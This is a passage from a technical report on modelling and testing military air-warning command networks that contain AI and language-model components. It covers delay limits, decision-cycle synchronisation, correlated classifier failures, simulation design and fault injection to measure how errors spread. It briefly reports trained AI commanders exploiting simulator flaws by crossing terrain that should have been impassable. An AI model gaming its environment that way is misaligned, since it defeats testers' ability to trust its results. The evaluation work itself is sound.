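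When several components adjust to each other, the topology affects how much delay they can tolerate. *Consensus dynamics and coherence in hierarchical small-world networks* (2023) credits Olfati-Saber and Murray with the network version of the limit, *d* < π/(2λ), where *d* is the delay and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix built from the links and their strengths. *Synchronization in complex networks* (2008) specifies that the result applies to a fixed, connected network with two-way links and the same delay on each. Six components that correct towards their neighbours with a strength of 0.1 per minute can tolerate a delay of up to 4.2 minutes if they are arranged in a line. If five of them exchange corrections only with the sixth, the limit falls to 2.6 minutes. *Modeling and optimizing a distributed power network* (2013) notes that networks with hubs generally have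 this weakness, and many command networks have a headquarters as their hub.

The effect of a delay also depends on its source. Atay (2016), in *On the duality between consensus problems and Markov processes*, distinguishes processing delay from propagation delay. With processing delay, a component takes time to act on the difference between its neighbour's value and its own, so both values are old by the time it acts. The π/2 limit applies in this case. With propagation delay, the component compares its neighbour's old value with its own current value. Atay proves that the components then reach agreement however long the delay, provided the network is sufficiently connected. An engineer could therefore sometimes remove an instability by changing which values a component compares, without making any link faster.

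Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. In Atay's basic model without delays, the components settle on a weighted average of their starting values. If the component with the greatest weight starts with a false track, the others will move towards it.

The delay model suits quantities that a component adjusts continually, such as thresholds, search effort or the number of fighters on alert. It doesn't suit the withdrawal of a single track, because a late withdrawal misses a deadline but doesn't cause oscillation. The model also assumes a fixed delay and a correction proportional to the gap. A language-model planner may take five seconds on one request and 20 on the next, then change its whole plan at once, so the calculated limit is only a rough guide to when oscillation becomes a concern.

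### Coupled decision cycles

The people and AI components in a command network make decisions in repeating cycles that run at different speeds. The Kuramoto model, which the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto developed to explain how oscillators fall into step, represents each cycle as a point moving round a circle:

dθᵢ/d*t* = ωᵢ + Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the position of participant *i* in its cycle, ωᵢ is its natural speed, and *K*ᵢⱼ is how strongly it adjusts to participant *j*. A participant speeds up when it is behind a partner and slows down when it is ahead.

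For two participants who adjust to each other with equal strength *K*, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between them changes at a rate of (ω₁ − ω₂) − 2*K* sin(gap). A sine can't exceed 1, so the gap can hold steady only if

|ω₁ − ω₂| ≤ 2*K*

Suppose the approver naturally takes four minutes per decision and the response planner takes two. Their speeds, 2π/4 and 2π/2 radians per minute, differ by 1.57, so they lock together if *K* is at least 0.79. If a new language model makes the planner six times faster, cutting its cycle to 20 seconds, the required *K* rises to 8.6, so the two must adjust to each other 11 times as strongly. If the planner never waits for the approver, the approver has to do all the adjusting. The required *K* then doubles, and if the cycles lock, they run at the planner's pace. An approver could keep up by accepting options without reading them,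 and this would still count as success in the model.

Alexander Kalloniatis, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, has done much of the work applying this model to headquarters. In *Modelling distributed decision-making in Command and Control using stochastic network synchronisation* (2020), Kalloniatis, McLennan-Smith and Roberts treated θ as a person's place in a cycle of perceiving and acting. They took the network from an earlier study that mapped who and what staff at a military headquarters relied on, for routine work and in a crisis. They also added random jumps, mostly forwards, because experienced people under time pressure tend to skip ahead in a decision. They tuned the model until the routine network stayed in step, as the real staff did, then switched to the crisis network. The probability of incoherent decisions rose because some participants in that network needed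 a great deal of information.

In *Hybrid Human-Autonomous C2 systems*, the undated slides of a related talk, Kalloniatis put the chance of losing synchrony in the crisis network at 13%. He attributed this to greater centralisation and identified the least connected member of the operations watch, who had only two links, as a likely weak point. He counted the result as validation because organisational theory predicts that centralised structures cope worse in a crisis, though he called it "crude but such is the data". That description seems fair, because agreement with a general theory supports the direction of the effect but gives little reason to trust the 13% figure.

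In the slides, Kalloniatis also added AI agents to the headquarters and gave them faster, smoother cycles than people, without the jumps. He concluded that AI was "not a universal panacea", since a poor balance between AI and human agents could make the system unstable. When he made one configuration run faster, he got his best single run, but the exceptions were worse. The assumption of smoothness now looks doubtful for language-model agents, whose answers can change abruptly after a small change in the input.

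Coupling strength is the hardest quantity to measure. Kalloniatis and McLennan-Smith (2023), in *Calibrating Coupling for Collaboration with Kuramoto*, estimated it from the size at which teams stop working well. They assumed that people give less attention to each link as their links increase, which makes the largest team that can stay in step roughly proportional to the coupling strength divided by the spread of natural speeds. They set this ratio using management research that puts the limit for task-based teams at five to eight people. With a limit of eight, they calculated that an organisation with a single leader should stay in step up to a size of between 9 and 14. Later studies of managers found a median of ten subordinates and a maximum of 14, but earlier writers recommended no more than five or six, so almost any answer in this range would have had some support. The calibration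 also covers only teams without technological support, so an analyst can't apply it directly to a team that includes AI agents.

Extensions of the model add opponents. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) includes a "frustration" term for how far ahead of the others each participant tries to stay, and links the decision cycles to equations for combat losses. *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (2020) models three networks, Blue, Green and Red, and finds ranges of settings in which Blue's decisions stay ahead of Red's. These models are useful for exploring Boyd's claim about speed, but they represent only the timing of decisions, so a side that decides first counts as ahead even if its decision is bad.

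In *C2 and the Kuramoto Model*, Dekker (2017) interprets the same equation differently. For him, the difference between two angles represents the level of conflict between two units' plans, and an angle means nothing by itself. To test this, he built a simple combat simulation in which eight infantry vehicles and eight artillery units, linked by one of six networks, tried to cross a battlefield held by 40 enemy units. He ran it 1,000 times for each network. The networks that synchronised better in the Kuramoto model also produced more agreement between units about which vehicle was leading. On average, 5.46 vehicles got across when at least three independent paths joined every pair of units, and 4.42 when the loss of one unit could split the network. Dekker says this evidence doesn't apply to Kalloniatis's interpretation. The evidence is also limited to six networks and a comparison between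 two simple models.

Dekker also warns about artefacts, features of a model with no counterpart in reality. For example, Kuramoto networks that contain large rings can settle into a pattern where each member is slightly ahead of the next, all the way round, and never synchronise. Military plans don't lie on a circle, so this pattern is no reason to avoid rings in a real network.

Dekker (2013) ran an earlier set of simulations, reported in *Self-Synchronisation in C2 Networks*, to study how units align without detailed orders from above. He gave 120 simulated agents random directions of travel, let each align with its neighbours in the network, and timed how long the group took to agree. Across 65 networks, the best predictor of this time was the average distance *D*, the mean number of links between two agents. When *D* was 3 or more, the median time was about 16.4 × *D*^2.23 steps, so doubling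 *D* from 3 to 6 would raise it from about 190 steps to 890.

He also found an exception in a network of six tightly knit clusters. Its agents took 1,078 steps to align, but only 754 after he removed most of the links inside the clusters, even though this increased the average distance. Dense clusters agree quickly among themselves but are then slow to agree with each other. He suggests that a coalition could therefore slow the whole force by improving communications within each national contingent.

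This concern is plausible for networks in which each service connects its own AI components first, but it depends on the model. When Dekker ran the same two networks through the Kuramoto model, the order reversed, and the network with fewer links took 13,199 steps while the other took 11,490. The exponent in the formula also changes, from 1 in several earlier models and experiments with people to about 4 in the Kuramoto model. The finding that shorter paths help a group to align has much broader support than any particular number of steps.

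None of these models includes what one participant tells another. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, examine what is communicated using a diagram instead of an equation. They draw a human decision loop beside a machine one, mark each point where information passes between them, and ask what could go wrong there. They ask, for example, whether the machine answers repeated inputs consistently, whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the output, and whether the person is using the output as its designers intended. They then trace each failure forwards and backwards through the diagram.

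Their invented example is an AI assistant that proposes a landing order to air traffic controllers. If the order keeps changing, controllers may start to ignore it, or they may follow it without understanding it. One remedy for an unstable signal is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and switching off. In the air-warning network, identification could label a track hostile when its confidence rises above 60% and remove the label only when it falls below 40%. The added delay would stop the label flickering, but it would also make a wrong label last longer. The method of analysis doesn't produce rates or thresholds, but it can help find interactions that a later model or simulation should include.

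### Shared causes

Engineers often add redundant components so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose the air-warning network uses three classifiers instead of one, each classifier misses 1% of hostile aircraft, and identification misses an aircraft only if all three do. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same aircraft with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose a tenth of each classifier's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as a type of aircraft absent from their shared training data. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If *q* is the miss rate and *b* is the shared fraction, the probability that all three miss is approximately:

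*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)³

The shared cause contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the joint miss rate, and the independent misses contribute less than one in a million. All three classifiers therefore miss the same case about once in a thousand, a thousand times as often as the independent calculation suggests. A fourth classifier with the same weakness would make almost no difference. Cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce the joint miss rate about tenfold, so engineers would gain more from a classifier with different training data or a different type of sensor.

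Shared causes can make classifiers fail together more often even when their errors aren't identical. Suppose that each of three classifiers misses 0.5% of hostile aircraft in good weather and 5.5% in bad weather, and that one case in ten occurs in bad weather. Each misses 1% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, all three miss together about once in 60,000 cases, which is 17 times the rate if their misses were fully independent.

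The beta-factor formula shows how much a claim of redundancy depends on independence. It is most misleading when an analyst treats the shared fraction as a constant. The analyst might measure that fraction in peacetime traffic, but an enemy who discovers a common weakness will exploit it, and then nearly all misses will be shared. The formula also ignores causes that affect only two of the three. Experiments on language models, covered later, give some idea of how often different models fail together.

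Shared causes also undermine the cascade formula, which assumes that each receiver accepts or rejects an error independently. The planner and the summary component use the same language model, so their responses to an error are unlikely to be independent.

### Agent-based and system-dynamics models

An agent-based model gives each participant its own rules, whereas the formulas so far treat components as nearly interchangeable. The model lets the participants interact and records what happens. Here "agent" means any simulated participant, with or without AI. In MANA, a combat model from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency, units sense what is nearby and move according to how strongly friends, enemies and their objective attract or repel them. These movements may produce a front line or an encirclement that nobody programmed.

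Military analysts call such stripped-down models distillations. *WISDOM-II*, by Yang, Curtis and colleagues, says that distillations help people understand combat, but argues that existing ones couldn't meet the needs of networked warfare. It proposes a model built around the network.

An agent-based model of the air-warning network could test the earlier worry that the steerable radar gets stuck in a sector where closer searching creates false tracks. The radar would move on only if fusion dropped false tracks faster than the search created them. The analyst could vary both rates to find where the radar starts getting stuck. This kind of model is good at showing that a set of rules can produce a pattern, but that does not establish that the real network will behave that way, because several sets of rules may produce the same pattern, and the modeller may have invented all of them.

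System dynamics tracks totals rather than individuals. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as a backlog of unread alerts, and a flow is the rate at which it rises or falls. The method suits slow feedback, for instance when a growing backlog makes the approver skim and let through errors that create more alerts.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, use it to model a human planner and an AI assistant. Their six stocks include the person's trust in the AI (*T*), their shared awareness of the situation (*S*), the authority delegated to the AI (*U*) and the person's workload (*C*). In their worked case, authority changes at the rate

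d*U*/d*t* = 0.45*T* + 0.35*S* − 0.25σ

where σ is uncertainty in the environment. The pair start with *T* = 0.40, *S* = 0.25 and σ = 0.35. Trust adds 0.18, and the effects of awareness and uncertainty cancel exactly, so authority starts to rise at 0.18 per unit of time.

The scenario is a cyberattack on air-defence servers in a coastal city, and the pair must judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For the first half hour, learning and trust improve. Trust then collapses faster than the oversight loop can reduce the AI's authority, so the eventual withdrawal is abrupt. The plan passes the test for only 44% of the one-hour planning window.

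Every number in the case is hypothetical, and Maathuis and Cools call for validation in other military settings. But a reader can inspect each assumption in their model. For example, the workload equation is d*C*/d*t* = θ₁*TR* − θ₂(1 − *U*), where *TR* is the rate of incoming tasks and 1 − *U* is the share of the work that the person still does by hand. As printed, workload grows more slowly when the person does more by hand, which is the opposite of the effect intended in the accompanying text. A reviewer can spot this reversed sign quickly, but the same mistake in a large simulation might go unnoticed for years.

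System dynamics can model gradual change, such as a dangerous drift in trust and workload over a watch or a month. It is poorly suited to studying a single false track because it models averages rather than individual tracks.

### Metamodels

A detailed simulation may take hours to run and have dozens of inputs. A metamodel is a formula that approximates how the simulation's output depends on its inputs, so analysts can explore many cases quickly. *Mathematical modelling of information age conflict* (Moffat, 2006) describes two ways to find one. The first is to run the simulation many times and fit a curve to the results, which does not require knowing how the simulation works. The second is to look for a symmetry, such as behaviour that stays the same when the units of measurement change, and use it to restrict the possible formulas.

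Moffat illustrates the second approach with Lanchester's equations, a century-old model of attrition in which each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. The four inputs are the initial size of each force, *r*₀ and *b*₀, and the effectiveness of each unit, *k*ᵣ and *k*_b. They combine into one number, *L* = *k*ᵣ*r*₀² / (*k*_b*b*₀²), and battles with the same *L* follow the same course in proportion to the size of the forces. If Red has twice as many units as Blue and equally effective weapons, *L* is 4, so Blue would need weapons four times as effective as Red's to fight to a draw.

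Lanchester's equations assume large blocks of troops who can all see and shoot each other. Moffat wanted a formula for dispersed forces that form and re-form groups. His theory predicted that casualties would rise in proportion to firepower raised to a fixed exponent (a power law). *Emergent behaviour* (Moffat, Smith and Witty, 2006) tested this by running MANA many thousands of times on a supercomputer. In one scenario the exponents were between 0.74 and 0.95, so doubling a side's firepower multiplied enemy losses by 1.7 to 1.9.

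The same results show that a good fit can fail outside its range. The tests covered firepower settings from 0.01 to 0.1. At the weakest Red setting, the fitted formula predicts that Red loses 82% of its force when Blue's firepower is 0.1. When Blue's firepower is 0.14, slightly outside the tested range, the formula predicts that Red loses more units than it has. The power law must stop holding at some point, but the fitted line does not show where.

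For the air-warning network, a metamodel might predict withdrawal time from the planner's delay and the number of tracks. It would help analysts find the conditions worth simulating further. But if requests start to queue once there are more than 60 tracks, a curve fitted to quieter periods would badly underestimate the delay. A metamodel also reproduces the faults of its simulation. Moffat and colleagues showed that their formula describes MANA, but MANA would have to be validated separately to establish whether it describes combat.

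Formulas for averages are especially poor at representing rare events. In *Experimental Validation of Metamodels for Intelligent Agents in Conflict*, Moffat and Witty (2003) ran more than 100 repetitions of a scenario in ISAAC, an earlier combat model made for the US Marine Corps. A swarming Red force captured its objective in every repetition except one. Because Moffat and Witty had kept the data for each repetition, they could compare the exception with the others. The Blue defenders had formed groups of more varied sizes in the run that Blue won.

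## Building a simulation that contains the AI components

A simulation of the air-warning network has to supply everything the real one would meet during a watch: aircraft, birds and weather, radars that detect them imperfectly, links that delay messages, an enemy, and an approver. The builder must also decide, for each of the five AI components, whether to run the real software or a simpler substitute.

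### Real software, recordings and surrogates

The real component is the most faithful choice because it includes all its faults, even those nobody has noticed. But it may be slow or expensive, the supplier may refuse to release it, and it needs realistic input. *Enhancing Operations by Applying Constructive Simulation and Artificial Intelligence* (Meyer zu Drewer and Schmitz, 2021) points out that constructive simulations, in which simulated people operate simulated equipment, can't help develop sensor fusion or object recognition, because they start from objects that have already been detected. The air-warning simulation therefore needs a separate radar model that generates individual detections, including false ones, so that fusion, identification and ranking can run unchanged.

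A recording plays back a component's earlier output. It takes almost no computation and is identical every time, but it can't respond to changes in the rest of the network. If ranking turns the steerable radar north, but the recording comes from a run in which the radar turned south, the recorded detections will be from the wrong area of sea. Recordings are safer for things the network doesn't influence, such as a day of civil air traffic.

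A surrogate is a simpler, faster stand-in that does react. For identification, it could be a table of how often the real classifier gives each label to each type of aircraft. For the planner, it could be a program that chooses among typical plans as often as the real planner does, after a realistic delay. (Unlike a metamodel, a surrogate replaces only one part of the simulation.)

A surrogate can have the right error rate and still be badly wrong if its errors don't persist as the real component's do. Suppose the real classifier mislabels one aircraft in 20 and keeps mislabelling it for as long as it is in view. A surrogate with an independent 5% chance of error at each update would have the same error rate. But it would mislabel only one aircraft in 8,000 on all of its first three updates, whereas the real classifier would do so for one in 20. Most of the surrogate's mistakes would disappear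 at the next update, before anyone had acted on them.

If the builder replaces the planner with a surrogate but keeps the real summary component, the surrogate's tidy free text will be easier to summarise than the planner's, and the simulation will miss errors caused by odd phrasing. The surrogate could instead select from stored plans written by the real planner. If the builder replaces both components, the surrogates' errors need to be correlated, because the same language model produces both the plan and the summary in the real system.

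### The simulated world and the enemy

The simulation holds a complete record of where every aircraft and flock of birds is, which Meyer zu Drewer and Schmitz call the ground truth. They separate it from friendly units' reports about themselves, which may be late, and from sensor information about the enemy, which may be late or false. The AI components must not receive the ground truth. They should work from the reports and sensor information, as a human operator would, while the tester uses the ground truth to assess their output.

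Meyer zu Drewer and Schmitz give the example of a service that fills gaps in the picture of an enemy force. It receives reports of two tanks, one on each side of a forest. The enemy's tank companies have ten tanks each and would not split around a forest, so the service infers that there are two companies, with nine undetected tanks on each side. This would be hard to check in the field, but in a simulation a program can count the tanks. They used GESI, a simulation for training headquarters staff, to supply data for developing and testing such services. They reported good results but gave no figures, and had not yet tried the services with military staff.

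They also found it hard to generate realistic falsehoods, because a service can easily filter out false reports that follow a simple pattern. In the air-warning simulation, false detections that follow no pattern are also easy to filter out. If the radar model scatters them at random, few will line up from one sweep to the next, fusion will discard nearly all of them, and the simulation will contain hardly any false tracks to withdraw. The model therefore needs clutter that moves as waves and birds do.

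A simulation can't test what its builder leaves out of the simulated world. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams build AI planning tools, which officers then use in a simulated battle. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that in the second sprint the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. A general described the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

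In the third sprint, the simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official Air Force account, reports that the best AI tools scored 97% for viable plans, against 48% for plans that people made. This is weak evidence that the tools had overcome the earlier weakness. It also compares the best machine results with human results in general.

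The simulated enemy can follow a script, which makes runs easy to compare but lets developers tune the network to the script. An enemy that learns may find attacks that the script's writers did not think of. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes AI commanders trained in a modified version of the strategy game *StarCraft II* and in OpSim, a military simulator. In OpSim, the trained commander lost 0.4 units per battle on average, compared with about 4 for a commander that followed rules written by military experts.

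Learning agents also exploit mistakes in the simulator. In early experiments, one of the trained commanders sent armoured vehicles across terrain that should have been impassable. Goecks and colleagues warn that developers often discover such tricks only when they inspect the agent's behaviour after training. An enemy trained against the air-warning network might find that the simulated radar never detects anything on the boundary between two sectors. The builder would then have to check whether the real radar has the same gap before reporting a fault in the network.

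### Links that delay and lose messages

The map of the air-warning network gives the maximum permitted delay for each link. In a simulation, the delay should depend on the traffic. Suppose a link carries ten messages a second and a raid has left 300 track updates waiting. A withdrawal that joins the back of the queue waits 30 seconds. If every component then uses its full time limit, the withdrawal takes 85 seconds to reach the screens instead of 55.

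Jamming needs its own model because it causes losses in bursts. If a link loses 10% of messages independently and fusion sends each withdrawal three times, all three copies are lost once in 1,000 withdrawals. If a jammer instead blocks the link completely for one minute in every ten, three copies sent within a second are all lost about once in ten withdrawals.

In *A Simulation Testbed for the Analysis of Desired Emergent Properties*, Szabo, Craggs and colleagues (2018) studied queues of this kind in a simulated land battle. Twenty units crossed enemy terrain over about 1,800 time steps, taking turns to transmit and trying to keep one another informed of their positions. Each unit's software sorted outgoing messages by priority, then handed them to a radio that sent them in order of arrival. When the software handed messages over immediately, they piled up in the radio's queue and their priorities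 no longer mattered.

The remedy was to hold messages back whenever the radio's queue reached a set length. This cut the average delay in position updates from 485 steps to 52 when each turn had room for 15 messages, but raised it from 620 to 688 when there was room for only ten. Both queues worked as designed, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

Each of these averages comes from ten runs, which is enough to detect a ninefold difference but not a rare failure. Szabo and colleagues call their model of the queues rudimentary and left out the details of the radio network. The reversal at ten messages is still a useful warning that a tester who simulated only moderate jamming could recommend a rule that worsens the effects of severe jamming.

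### Keeping the clocks consistent

Szabo and colleagues' testbed advances in ticks, and in each tick every unit does whatever is due. This is simple to build, but events within one tick have no natural order. Suppose a tick lasts one second and fusion withdraws a track 0.3 seconds after creating it. If both messages arrive in the same tick, the program's internal ordering determines which is handled first, so the simulation can't reliably show what happens when a withdrawal arrives before the message that created the track.

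*Discrete-event simulation* avoids this. The program keeps a list of future events, each with an exact time. It takes the earliest event, moves the clock to that time, carries out the event and adds any new events that result. For example, fusion withdraws a false track, track 12, at 100.0 seconds, and the program schedules the withdrawal to reach identification at 101.2. If jamming delays the message creating the track, so that it arrives at 101.5, the program processes the withdrawal first and the false track survives. The clock jumps from one event to the next, so a quiet hour takes almost no computing time.

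Builders often need to connect simulators that different organisations wrote for other purposes. They usually use the High Level Architecture (HLA), a standard that IEEE last revised in 2025. Each simulator is a *federate*, and together they form a *federation*. A shared data model defines what they exchange, and software called the run-time infrastructure delivers the messages and coordinates the clocks. StandICT.eu's *IEEE P1516*, a summary of the standard, notes that a federate can also be an interface to a live system, so a real command display could join the simulation.

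Suppose the radar simulator has reached 100.0 seconds and the communications simulator is ready to process an event at 100.8. The communications simulator has to wait if the radar might still send a message dated 100.4. Each federate therefore declares a *lookahead*, the shortest interval between its current time and the date of anything it may send. With a lookahead of 0.5 seconds, the radar can't send anything dated before 100.5, so the communications simulator can process events before that time but must hold the one at 100.8 until the radar advances. A longer lookahead reduces the waiting, but it can't exceed the shortest time in which the real radar could affect another part of the network.

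*A Discussion of Time Management Concepts and Time Constraint Equations* (Dexter and Crues, 2025) describes these services as critical to technical simulations such as NASA's models of space systems. The paper covers federations whose members run at different rates. For example, a radar model that advances in 20-millisecond steps and an aircraft model that advances in 50-millisecond steps reach the same simulated time only every 100 milliseconds.

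Some federations run without coordinated clocks. The *2025 Annual Review* (2026) of NATO's Modelling and Simulation Centre of Excellence describes CASTLE, which connects tools that predict the spread of chemical or radioactive material to simulations of military units. Its wargaming platform can share objects through HLA without time management. A lag of a few seconds hardly matters on a map of contaminated ground, but it could change whether a withdrawal meets a 60-second limit.

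Real command software is also hard to include in a simulation because it often follows the actual time of day, while a simulation can run fast, pause or restart. Meyer zu Drewer and Schmitz found this problem still unsolved. If one component of the air-warning network follows the actual time, an eight-hour watch takes eight hours to simulate. The builder must then either get the supplier to make that component accept a simulated clock or run many copies of the simulation in parallel.

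### Putting people in the simulation

Simulating 10,000 eight-hour watches with a human approver would take 80,000 hours of that person's time, or about 44 working years. Most runs therefore need a model of the approver. The model might pick a reading time at random and then accept or reject an option, with acceptance more likely as the backlog grows. If it rejects 90% of bad options however the summary describes them, the simulation can't show confident wording misleading the approver. Sessions with real officers can show how much the wording matters, and may reveal reactions the modeller didn't expect.

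Britain's Intelligent Ship project had naval personnel work with a network of real AI software. *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, by Tate, Purvis and colleagues, describes the second phase, which the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) completed in March 2022. Companies built ten AI applications for jobs such as navigation and predicting threats, and Dstl supplied an eleventh. The applications exchanged messages through a common hub, the Intelligent Ship AI Network. The hub chose which application would answer each request, so engineers could replace one application without altering the rest. It could also hold an output until a person approved it.

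In four events, Royal Navy advisers ran the simulated ship through parts of a scenario that included route planning, air defence and damage control. People passed information between the AI applications in one arrangement, while the applications exchanged it directly in the other. The direct links made operators feel less hurried, especially during air defence and damage control, but their awareness of the situation appeared to fall during planning and transit, and they trusted the system less.

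Tate and colleagues call these effects only "potentially" significant. The measurements were the operators' own ratings, and the operators used the directly linked version first, so practice may have improved their awareness in the second arrangement. The result is still plausible, since people who no longer carry information between systems have less reason to read it. This suggests measuring what the approver in the air-warning network knows, as well as how busy the approver feels.

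The project did not test how the network fails. The hub corrected incomplete and inaccurate simulation data, and Tate and colleagues left the effects of poor data and broken components to future work. They did examine one weakness an enemy could use. An application called Blue Mirror tried to predict the ship's changes of course from information an opponent could observe, and was right 50% to 90% of the time, depending on how precise the prediction had to be.

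The US Air Force took a similar step in May 2026. Its earlier sprints had each tested a single type of decision. The new experiment, MASH, connected three AI services from different teams, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). One service identified and categorised possible targets, another matched them with suitable forces, and the third turned the matches into courses of action. An orchestrator from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

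One officer said that a task had taken 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that the team could now complete five or six in the same time. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) quotes the project's director as saying that the experiment was proving that a "plug-and-play" approach works. The published evidence supports this for connecting the software and working faster, but it doesn't include how often mistakes by the first service reached the final plan. DefenseScoop reported that analysis of the data was still under way.

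The officer's comparison also includes the effect of a week's practice. ExecutiveGov reports that battle managers in a DASH experiment also worked with their existing tools first, then tried the prototypes in a similar scenario. Practice therefore favoured the new tools, whereas in the Intelligent Ship trials it favoured the arrangement without direct links. Testers can separate the effect of practice from that of the arrangement by having half the crews start with each arrangement.

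### Recording and replaying runs

A complete log records the simulated time, sender, receiver and content of every message. A checker can then test any property after the run, including properties proposed months later. To investigate a failure, the tester also needs the version of each component, the contents of its memory at the start, every language-model request and response, and the random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence.

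The weather, the enemy, the links and each surrogate should have separate random number generators. If they share one, a planner surrogate that draws one extra number will change the weather for the rest of the watch, and the tester can no longer compare two planners under the same conditions.

Engineers can reproduce a failed run exactly by feeding the recorded responses back into the simulation, and then examine it one message at a time. They can also restart the live components repeatedly from a state saved just before the failure to see how often it recurs. If a withdrawn track stays on the screen in 97 of 100 restarts, something earlier in the watch had made the failure almost inevitable, whereas if it stays in only two, chance played a much larger part.

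Logs can also help while an experiment is running. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the Air Force laboratory's software assessed runs in real time, with and without the companies' tools, so developers and operators could see a tool's effect immediately.

### What language-model agents add

Two runs with identical seeds can still differ if they contain a live language model, because the model normally chooses its words partly at random. Switching off this randomness may not fix the problem with a hosted model. The service groups requests differently from one moment to the next, which can cause small rounding differences that change a word, and that word may lead to a different plan.

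Testers can measure this variation by running 50 scenarios ten times each. If most failures occur in a few scenarios, the situation matters most. If they are spread thinly over many, the model's variation probably matters more. Running 500 different scenarios once each usually gives a better estimate of the overall violation rate, though, because repeats of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

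The speed of the model service can distort the results too. If the simulated clock stops while the planner waits for the language model, the plan arrives in zero simulated time and always meets its deadline. If the clock keeps running, the result depends on how busy the service is at the time, and a tester who runs 100 watches at once may cause the delays. It is better to stop the clock, wait for the response, and schedule its arrival after a delay drawn from measurements on the equipment that headquarters will use. Those measurements should include busy periods, when requests are longer and more of them arrive together.

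The tester must also restore the memory to a known state before each run, including the log that each watch inherits and any other stored files. Otherwise, each run will depend on the one before. But restoring it every time hides faults that build up over several watches, such as remarks that remain in the log after their tracks have gone. Some trials should therefore simulate a week of consecutive watches and clear the memory only at the end.

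### The cost of 10,000 runs

The cost depends mainly on how often the simulation calls the language model. If the planner produces 30 plans an hour and each plan needs one summary, an eight-hour watch needs 480 calls, half for plans and half for summaries. Assume that each call takes ten seconds and costs two cents, and that simulating the rest of the watch takes four minutes on a machine that costs ten cents an hour. These figures are invented, but four minutes is cautious for a fast simulator. Goecks and colleagues ran 212,000 battles in OpSim in 44 hours on 39 parallel workers, or about 29 seconds of one worker's time per battle.

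The table gives the resources needed to run 10,000 watches on 100 machines. The last two rows include the 300 full watches that the tester must run with the real language model to build and check the surrogates.

| How the planner and summary run | Time per watch | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real language model, in real time | 8 hours | 33 days | $104,000 |
| Real language model, clock stops during calls | 84 minutes | 6 days | $97,000 |
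| Real language model near withdrawals, surrogates otherwise | 9 minutes | 19 hours | $9,100 |
| Surrogates throughout | 4 minutes | 11 hours | $3,000 |

Stopping the clock saves time but little money, because the number of calls stays the same. Using surrogates cuts the cost by about 97%. If policy calls for a new language model every month, the tester must repeat the exercise monthly and build new surrogates, since the old ones imitate the previous model. The approach in the second row would then cost about $1.2 million a year, and the one in the last row about $36,000.

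The design that needs the least computation can miss the fault the tester is looking for. Suppose each watch contains three withdrawals, and the real planner ignores one withdrawal in 1,000 and keeps mentioning the withdrawn track. In 10,000 watches this would cause about 30 violations, 30 times the permitted number. But the 300 full watches contain only 900 withdrawals, and the planner has a 41% chance of handling all of them correctly. The surrogate would then lack the fault, and all 10,000 runs could pass.

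The mixed design in the third row switches to the real language model for ten minutes around each withdrawal, which takes 30 calls per watch instead of 480. The real model therefore handles all 30,000 withdrawals, and the fault should appear about 30 times, for less than a tenth of the cost of using the real model throughout. The design is less reliable for faults that begin before the switch. When the real model takes over, it works from a log the surrogates wrote. If their entries are cleaner than its own would have been, the simulation may underestimate how often a withdrawn track comes back.

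## Measuring how errors spread between AI agents

In a running simulation, the tester can wait for errors to occur or insert them deliberately, a method engineers call fault injection. Waiting is slow, and the tester then has to trace each failure back to its origin. With fault injection, the tester already knows what the error was and where and when it entered.

### The basic experiment

The tester takes a recorded run in which nothing went wrong and picks a handover, a point where one component passes its output to another. In this run, track 12 is based on one weak detection, and the fusion component reports this in a message to the identification component. The tester restores the network to its state just before the message, changes the entry for track 12 to "confirmed by two radars", and lets the later components run live.

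The tester also restarts the network from the same state without the change. These clean runs are needed because a language model sometimes overstates the evidence for a track even without an inserted fault. If the summary calls track 12 confirmed in three of 100 clean runs, about three such cases in every 100 altered runs probably have nothing to do with the inserted fault.

Next, the tester looks for later outputs that adopted the false claim. Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or reaches a conclusion that depends on it. They exclude outputs that mention the claim but reject it. A search for the inserted words would miss, for example, an option to launch fighters immediately that never mentions the two radars but makes sense only if both have seen the aircraft.

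The tester then repeats the experiment with other faults, handovers and topologies, changing one of these at a time. The faults should be plausible, because a test that used only obvious ones would exaggerate the network's ability to catch errors. A simple range check would catch a reported aircraft speed of 9,000 knots, for example. Richard and colleagues note that checks at handovers can identify malformed content but don't address correctly structured content that is wrong in substance.

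### What to measure

*Amplification* is the average number of later components that adopt an inserted fault, minus the average in the clean twins. *Time to detection* runs from the insertion to the first message in which a component or a person questions the false claim. The *share corrected* is the proportion of inserted faults that no longer appear in any component's current output after a set time, here two minutes.

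The table gives invented results for the air-warning network, with 100 altered runs for each of two handovers. In both cases the fault is the claim that two radars have confirmed track 12.

| Measure | Inserted before identification | Inserted before planning |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 1.9 (out of a possible 4) | 1.7 (out of a possible 2) |
| Runs in which the claim reaches the screens | 44 | 88 |
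| Runs with a detection within two minutes | 70 | 35 |
| Median time to detection, over all runs | 25 seconds | Over two minutes |
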